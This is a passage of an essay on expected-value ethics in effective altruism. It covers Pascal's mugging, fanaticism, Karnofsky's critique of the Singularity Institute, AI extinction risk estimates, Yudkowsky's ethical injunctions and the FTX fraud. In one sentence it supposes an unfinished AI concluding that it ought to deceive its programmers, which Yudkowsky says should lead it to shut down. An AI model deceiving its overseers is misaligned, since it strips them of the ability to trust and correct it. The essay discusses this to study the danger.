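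Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write down the right starting expectation for charities, and he trusted his intuition more than a formula that left out most of what he knew. This is roughly the opposite of "shut up and multiply", though he didn't reject expected value as a goal. Ord pointed out that someone can accept Karnofsky's whole argument and still choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated properly.

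Allowing for error doesn't always protect people from muggers, either. In a dialogue by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, Pascal plans how to respond to future muggers, knowing that he may misjudge their honesty. If he is going to rate a mugger's honesty as high, he should plan to refuse, because he will probably be too optimistic, and by his present probabilities the offer is worth only about three-quarters of its price. If he is going to rate the mugger's honesty as low, the mugger will offer him 1.5 × 10^20 days of happy life. Pascal should plan to pay in that case, because a very low estimate may be too low, and by his present probabilities the offer is worth more than 7,500 times its price.

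### Reckless, timid or circular

Philosophers have since shown that some of these costs are unavoidable. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone with one year left to live. As Tomi Francis summarizes the case in a passage quoted in *Puzzles for some*, she can swap the year for a ticket that gives her a 99.9% chance of ten years and otherwise kills her at once. She can also take more tickets, each of which multiplies the possible lifespan by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999:

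| Tickets | Chance of surviving | Years if she survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 10^1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 10^10,000 |

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, favoring a tiny chance of something enormous over a sure thing. It may be timid, allowing someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may be intransitive, so that each ticket is an improvement but the last gamble is no better than the first. Simple multiplication is reckless, and the limited scale of badness is timid. Strongly disbelieving muggers avoids neither problem, because the woman with the tickets knows her odds.

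*Puzzles for some* treats cases like this as a problem mainly for people who want a very formal theory of morality. Someone without such a theory can take a few tickets and stop, but she still has to turn down a ticket that looks as good as the last one she accepted.

Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, usually called fanaticism. On this view, for any modest good that is certain and any probability above zero, some benefit is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the modest good. Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse. One alternative limits how much value all of history can contain, so how much a new benefit adds depends on how close history already is to the limit. A donor choosing between two charities might then need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt, although neither charity can affect them.

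This is a strong objection to a ceiling on the world's total value, and it resembles the complaint that the badness of a headache can't depend on how many distant aliens have one. Accepting fanaticism means that, however good a certain outcome is, a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is preferable. A fanatic can still refuse to pay a mugger whose claim they think is too improbable for its size.

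### When caution favors extinction

Someone who dislikes long shots might turn to risk aversion, which could seem to favor preventing extinction if extinction is the worst thing that can happen. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, points out that a utilitarian should consider a long future full of misery worse than extinction.

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a wonderful future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a terrible one worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. In the theory of risk aversion that Lara Buchak developed, a person starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, but she may give the improvement less weight than its probability. If she squares the probability, survival is worth

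−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

and she should prefer extinction.

The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of a terrible future is only 10%, the same cautious person values survival at 62. Still, the example shows that a person can count every future life, be cautious about risk, and have no reason to want humanity to survive. Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to hasten extinction, and he expects many people to conclude instead that something is wrong with the utilitarian case for putting the far future first.

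### "But if there's even a chance"

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), Karnofsky explained why he did not recommend the institute. He argued that its plan, if it had any effect, would probably make an AI disaster more likely. Even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the institute's design for a "Friendly" AI, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once someone turned it on. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

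He thought it would be safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which ranks routes and lets the driver choose. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant. He doubted the organization itself because it had few impressive endorsements and no clear measure of its own success, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

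The institute's supporters often told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much, because even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, and added that the institute's most prominent members, including Yudkowsky, didn't accept the argument either. He considered preventing global catastrophes a promising cause, so he suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside until they found a better organization.

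Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and largely agreed. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about its past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly. In a longer reply, he wrote that the institute did not rely on tiny probabilities, because it thought its chance of making a large difference was not tiny. He and Yudkowsky also argued that tools could be dangerous in ways their designers had missed, and that companies would have strong incentives to turn them into agents that act on their own, as companies have since done.

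### Whether AI risk is a long shot

Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the term "Pascal's mugging". In *Pascal's Muggle*, he complains that people apply it to any charity with high stakes, even when the probability of success isn't low. He thinks people who live while humanity's future is undecided should expect to find many ways to influence it that are reasonably likely to work, so they would have no need to pursue unlikely ones.

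His allies have repeated the point. When the journalist Dylan Matthews used Pascal's mugging to question donations to MIRI, *A response to Matthews on AI risk* pointed out that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years before. But not all donors had rejected it. In 2011 GiveWell reported meeting many people who thought that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

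Current estimates of the danger from AI are far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far more intelligent than people, if built with anything like present methods, will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is less pessimistic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026), he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

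These estimates are judgments, and experts on AI have been badly wrong before, as Yudkowsky was about when it would arrive. But even if Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, there is still a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people, or 80 million expected deaths. Someone can take that risk seriously and still reject Pascal's mugging, which involves far smaller probabilities.

### What one person can change

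The chance that a catastrophe will happen differs from the chance that a particular donation or career will prevent it. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and $10 billion of work would lower it to 9%. If every dollar contributes equally, a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by one in a billion. On average, that would save eight of the people now alive, at $125 each. A researcher who did one ten-thousandth of the work over her career would lower the risk by one in a million and save 8,000 people on average.

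If the same $10 billion lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.999%, the danger would be just as great, but a donor who counts only living people should give to the malaria charity.

Even in the optimistic case, a chance of one in a billion seems small enough to make people suspicious. Yudkowsky accepts that an extra dollar for any large effort will change the odds very little, but denies that this is a Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk with voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but all the votes together certainly will. The probability is small because many people share the effect, and people can think the effect is real without believing an outlandish story.

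The comparison works only if the effort as a whole has a reasonable chance of succeeding, and high estimates of the danger don't establish that. Karnofsky's main objection in 2012 was to the claim that the institute would reduce the danger. Unlike a voter, who knows her vote won't count for the other side, someone who funds AI research can't be sure whether it will reduce the danger or increase it. If a $1,000 donation has six chances in a billion of preventing a catastrophe and five of causing one, it is well worth making. If the figures are reversed, it does more expected harm than almost anything else she could do with the money, and no one can measure either figure closely enough to tell which case applies.

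## Limits on acting on the result

In October 2008, nine months after telling his readers to shut up and multiply, Yudkowsky told them not to kill, lie or steal because a calculation seemed to favor it. Someone who does so causes definite harm for a benefit that may never come, whereas a donor who misjudges the odds may waste her money or back the wrong research.

### Rules against killing, lying and seizing power

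In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that bias can also affect the calculation itself. He writes that revolutionaries sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt people in charge, and then power corrupts them too. He thinks people evolved to behave this way because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If he is right, a person's impression that everyone would benefit if she took power is poor evidence that they would, because she would probably have the same impression if only she benefited.

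He calls this running on "corrupted hardware" and recommends rules against whatever the bias makes tempting. One such rule is that nobody should murder or cheat to seize power, even to help the tribe, because the tribe does better when people follow the rule. One reader asked what he meant by "corrupt" and whether powerful people really are more corrupt than others. He offers little evidence for the evolutionary story, but the rules make sense without it if people who decide to kill or steal for the common good are usually wrong.

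Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions*, published later that month, adds that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. Lying is an example, since a liar has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it. People had urged Yudkowsky to lie about the Singularity, the expected arrival of smarter-than-human machines, to win more support. He thought they had no idea of the risks.

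Suppose a woman calculates that committing a fraud would save 1,000 lives, but people who reach such conclusions are right only one time in ten. Each time they are wrong, they save nobody and cause 200 deaths. The expected effect of acting on her conclusion is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 200 = −80, a net loss of 80 lives, so she should not commit the fraud.

She might reply that she can include the one-in-ten figure in her calculation and break the rule only when the corrected total still favors it. Yudkowsky asks why the correction should be immune to the bias. Someone who resolves never to drive after drinking has the same reason not to reconsider at the end of a party, when they would be relying on judgment impaired by drink.

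### Ranking outcomes and deciding what to do

Philosophers distinguish a standard for ranking outcomes from a procedure for making decisions. A driver, for example, might rank outcomes by how safely everyone gets home, but not estimate her chance of a crash each night. She follows a rule because she expects it to work better than her estimates.

Readers of *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* recognized this structure from the British philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare imagined an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could calculate what was best, but he thought ordinary people usually do better by following rules. Yudkowsky calls his own version "reflective consequentialism".

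The distinction makes his posts largely consistent. In the dust specks post, he asked which outcome the reader would prefer. A reader can judge one person's torture the better outcome and still refuse to torture anyone, because people who think they have a good reason to torture are so often mistaken.

As an instruction for making decisions, "shut up and multiply" needs a restriction that the slogan leaves out. It works best for choosing between two rescues or two charities, when neither option breaks a serious rule and the person deciding gains nothing from the answer. When a calculation favors fraud, Yudkowsky wants people to distrust the calculation, but someone who knew only the slogan might instead distrust their own reluctance to commit fraud.

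Yudkowsky doesn't think the rules are sacred. If a philosopher asks whether to push one innocent person in front of a train to save five, and stipulates that nothing else will work, he suggests replying that no human could be in a position to know that. He admits that this seems like a dodge, since every legal system implies some answer to how many innocent people it may jail to catch the guilty. He still applies the prohibition to himself, but would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI without the human weakness for power pushed the person. If an unfinished AI concluded that it ought to deceive its programmers, however, he would want it to shut itself down without reconsidering, because a fault would probably have caused the conclusion.

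Yudkowsky also describes a case that strains one of his own rules. *Ethical Injunctions* proposes never murdering an innocent person who has helped you, even if it's the right thing to do. A few lines later, he tells the story of Knut Haukelid, who sabotaged a Norwegian ferry during the Second World War to keep heavy water from the German nuclear program. A watchman found the saboteurs and agreed to overlook them when they said they were fleeing the Gestapo. The saboteurs didn't warn him, and 18 people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he writes that he "can't say a word against" the sabotage.

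So Yudkowsky stops short of endorsing rules that hold in every possible situation. Such rules would also be hard to defend on his grounds. The *Introduction* to moral methodology on Utilitarianism.net, an online textbook, describes loyalty to rules that harm people as "rule worship". If rules matter because of their results, someone who somehow knew that a rule would do harm this time would have no reason to follow it. Yudkowsky answers that people hardly ever know this when they think they do.

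### Double or nothing with the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, which became the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away most of his fortune. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he tells the economist Tyler Cowen that he is a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, and that he feels "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare.

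Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play and keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to be sure that people on the first Earth could never have settled the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone would know the odds. He then accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

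After *n* rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51^*n*, and if anything is left there are 2^*n* Earths. The expected number of Earths is therefore (0.51 × 2)^*n* = 1.02^*n*:

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
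| 100 | 1 in 1.75 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.24 |

Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so playing another always has a higher expected value than quitting. Someone who maximizes expected value therefore never has a reason to stop, and there is no best moment to quit. If she never stops, she is certain to lose everything eventually.

Every round stakes everything won so far, so the results don't average out as they would across many separate bets. If a hundred separate planets each played once, about 51 would double, leaving around 102 planets, with almost no chance of losing them all.

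The game also differs from a rescue in who benefits. In Yudkowsky's choice between a sure rescue and a riskier one, the gamble could raise everyone's chance of living. In Cowen's game, everyone now alive goes from safety to a 49% chance of death, and the gains go to people on the new Earth who would otherwise never exist. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about rescues and still refuse to play even once, because she doesn't think creating new people makes up for killing existing ones.

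### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruists had praised Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, interviewed him as a model of an ambitious career. The interview's introduction, quoted in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, calls his high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational". The argument is that someone who plans to spend the money on herself should take a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion, since she will soon run out of useful things to buy, but someone who plans to give it away has much more use for the extra money.

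That is good advice for a small donor, whose winnings or losses barely change what a cause can afford. But 80,000 Hours described Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. (Longtermists give priority to improving the far future.) If the best projects get money first, losing a fortune of that size would do more harm than doubling it would do good.

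FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to AP (2026), customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction, writing that he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments.

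The most direct evidence about Sam Bankman-Fried's reasoning comes from Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, who helped run his trading firm, Alameda Research. She testified that he thought utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing "didn't work" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like 'don't lie'*). If so, he considered arguments of the kind Yudkowsky had made in 2008 and rejected them. His views also affected Ellison, who testified that when she started at Alameda she wouldn't have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets (Fortune, 2023).

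At the sentencing in March 2024, the defense lawyer said that Bankman-Fried made decisions with math in his head, not malice in his heart. The prosecutor replied that this was troubling, because he would do it again "if Mr. Bankman-Fried thought the mathematics would justify it" (White, *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*). Ellison had testified that Bankman-Fried would gladly flip a coin if tails would destroy the world and heads would make it twice as good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The judge, Lewis Kaplan, cited this as evidence of how Bankman-Fried ran his companies. A strict maximizer of expected value would be indifferent to the bet, because with a fair coin and an outcome exactly twice as good, the expected value doesn't change.

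There are good reasons to doubt that moral arithmetic explains the fraud. Futurism notes that Bankman-Fried had admitted that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried made political donations to raise his own profile. Kaplan also found that he had lied under oath, so his statements about his motives are weak evidence either way. Ellison, who took part in the fraud, may have wanted to blame his influence. Many people steal from their customers without any theory of ethics, and nobody can know whether Bankman-Fried would have been honest with a different one. If Ellison's testimony is accurate, though, his philosophy at least gave them both a way to dismiss rules that might have restrained them.

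The result of the bet doesn't settle whether it was wrong. A good bet can lose, and some of Alameda's investments later rose in value. Kaplan gave no credit for those gains. He said a thief who wins in Las Vegas with stolen money doesn't deserve a shorter sentence.

LessWrong's short definition of an *Ethical Injunction* uses robbing a bank for a good cause as its example of what not to do. The EA Forum post "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable", published on 10 November 2022, linked to Yudkowsky's essay on ends and means. The movement therefore had a rule against what Bankman-Fried did, but it is hard to know how many people who learned to "shut up and multiply" had also learned that rule.

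Utilitarianism.net's *The Abusability Objection* argues that potential abuse doesn't count against the truth of utilitarianism, because people can misuse true claims. This is a sound defense of a theory about which outcomes are better, but a weaker one of a slogan, because a slogan is meant to guide people and what they do after hearing it matters.

### Torres and Becker

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on existential risk and became a prominent critic of longtermism, has warned that people who believe in an astronomically valuable future could use that belief to excuse terrible harm to people alive now. The arithmetic supports this warning, because if 10^16 future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves an expected 10 million people. Someone who simply added up lives would kill a million people to achieve that reduction.

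The science writer Adam Becker makes related criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In *More Everything Forever a new book critique of EA*, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez summarizes the book's chapter on effective altruism and replies to it. Becker calls utilitarianism "ethical Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers to make them more productive. He compares the idea that ends justify means with the thinking of Lenin and Mao, and complains that "once a threat has been deemed existential, it's impossible to outweigh it" with any lesser threat.

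The last complaint is mostly fair when made against people who count an astronomical number of future lives, but not against those who count only people alive today.

Del Río Rodríguez, who doesn't consider himself a utilitarian, thinks the comparison with Lenin and Mao attacks a position that almost no effective altruist holds. He writes that the vast majority of utilitarians respect rules and social norms nearly all the time and try to be honest and trustworthy. He also complains that Becker says little about the movement's work against malaria and global poverty. He thinks Becker's case for paying more attention to climate change relies on selected experts, partly through an article by Torres.

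Even if most utilitarians follow the rules, a few who don't can do great damage. Del Río Rodríguez also thinks that everyone would accept killing one person to save some number of others, whether 50, 100 or 100,000. If he is right, someone who expects 10^16 future lives can always find enough lives at stake to exceed that number. A rule that allows killing only to save a very large number of lives therefore gives little protection when so many lives are at stake.

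Yudkowsky's rules do better because they address whether the person can trust her calculation. Higher stakes don't make her judgment more reliable, and they make a mistake more harmful. Someone who commits a crime to prevent an AI disaster might discredit the people working to prevent it and make the disaster more likely. If so, the same 10^16 lives are a reason not to commit the crime. But she has to accept the rule before she is tempted, because once she is tempted she may be very sure that she is the exception.

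### How much one person owes

How much to give is a much more common question than whether to commit fraud for the sake of humanity, because anyone with spare money faces it. Taken literally, the duty Yudkowsky describes to save as many lives as possible has no upper limit.

Suppose a woman takes home $60,000 a year and could live on $20,000. If $2,000 saves a life, the other $40,000 would save 20 people a year. If she gives a tenth of her income, she saves three and leaves 17 to die. The numbers are larger if future generations count. On the estimate that work to prevent extinction saves a future life for ten cents, the $5 she spends on a coffee could have saved 50 future lives.

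*Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* says most people think giving away substantial resources to help distant strangers is nice but not required, whereas utilitarianism makes it obligatory. Few people live as though it were obligatory, and those who believe it is can feel guilty about any purchase or hour off.

Yudkowsky describes a small case of this in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009). On a walk, he saw a car in a driveway with its trunk open and rang the doorbell to tell the owner. He then asked himself whether he could defend this as the best use of a minute, since he already worked for a nonprofit. He decided it was a "selfish good deed" that restored his willpower, and he suspected that his altruism would fade if he got used to walking past problems.

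He advises buying good feelings ("fuzzies") and good results ("utilons") separately. For the feelings, he suggests that a new billionaire anonymously give $10,000 to a struggling woman who is about to drop out of college. For status, the billionaire can give $100,000 to a fashionable prize and brag about it. The rest should go wherever each dollar is expected to do the most good, based on cold calculation. He thinks the billionaire should spend at least 20 times as much on results as on feelings.

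Under the warm-glow explanation of scope insensitivity, donors can get the glow from a small gift and then ignore it when choosing where to give larger amounts.

The 20-to-1 ratio is a guess. A billionaire who spends $10 million on results and $500,000 on feelings saves 5,000 people at $2,000 each, and could have saved 250 more by spending the $500,000 on results too. Spending it on feelings saves more lives only if she would otherwise have lost interest and given less than $10 million in all. Yudkowsky offers no evidence about how often that happens, and says that what restores willpower differs from person to person.

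The utilitarian writer Brian Tomasik welcomed the proposal. In a forum post, Tomasik (2009) suggested that, since people have limited empathy, it may be too demanding to ask them to shut up and multiply over "every last cent". A later reader on the EA Forum objected to treating gifts to soup kitchens and places of worship only as a way to keep donors motivated, because those gifts also help people and hold communities together.

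In the essay, Yudkowsky also drops the harshest part of his earlier view. He tells the billionaire to donate "however much money you wanted to give to charity" as effectively as possible, but doesn't say how much to give. The woman with $60,000 could follow this advice and give $6,000.

Resting because it helps her keep giving won't relieve her guilt for long if she still believes she must maximize. She has to keep asking whether she needs the rest, and she is a poor judge of that. She may exaggerate her needs because it suits her, or feel so guilty that she denies them until she is exhausted. If she chooses a fixed share of her income in advance, she doesn't have to reconsider the question at every purchase. Del Río Rodríguez mentions that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two of effective altruism's best-known advocates, donate up to 50% and 30% of their incomes, respectively.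 A calculation can help her choose where to give her share, but if she rejects the duty to maximize, she needs another reason to choose a tenth, a third or a half.
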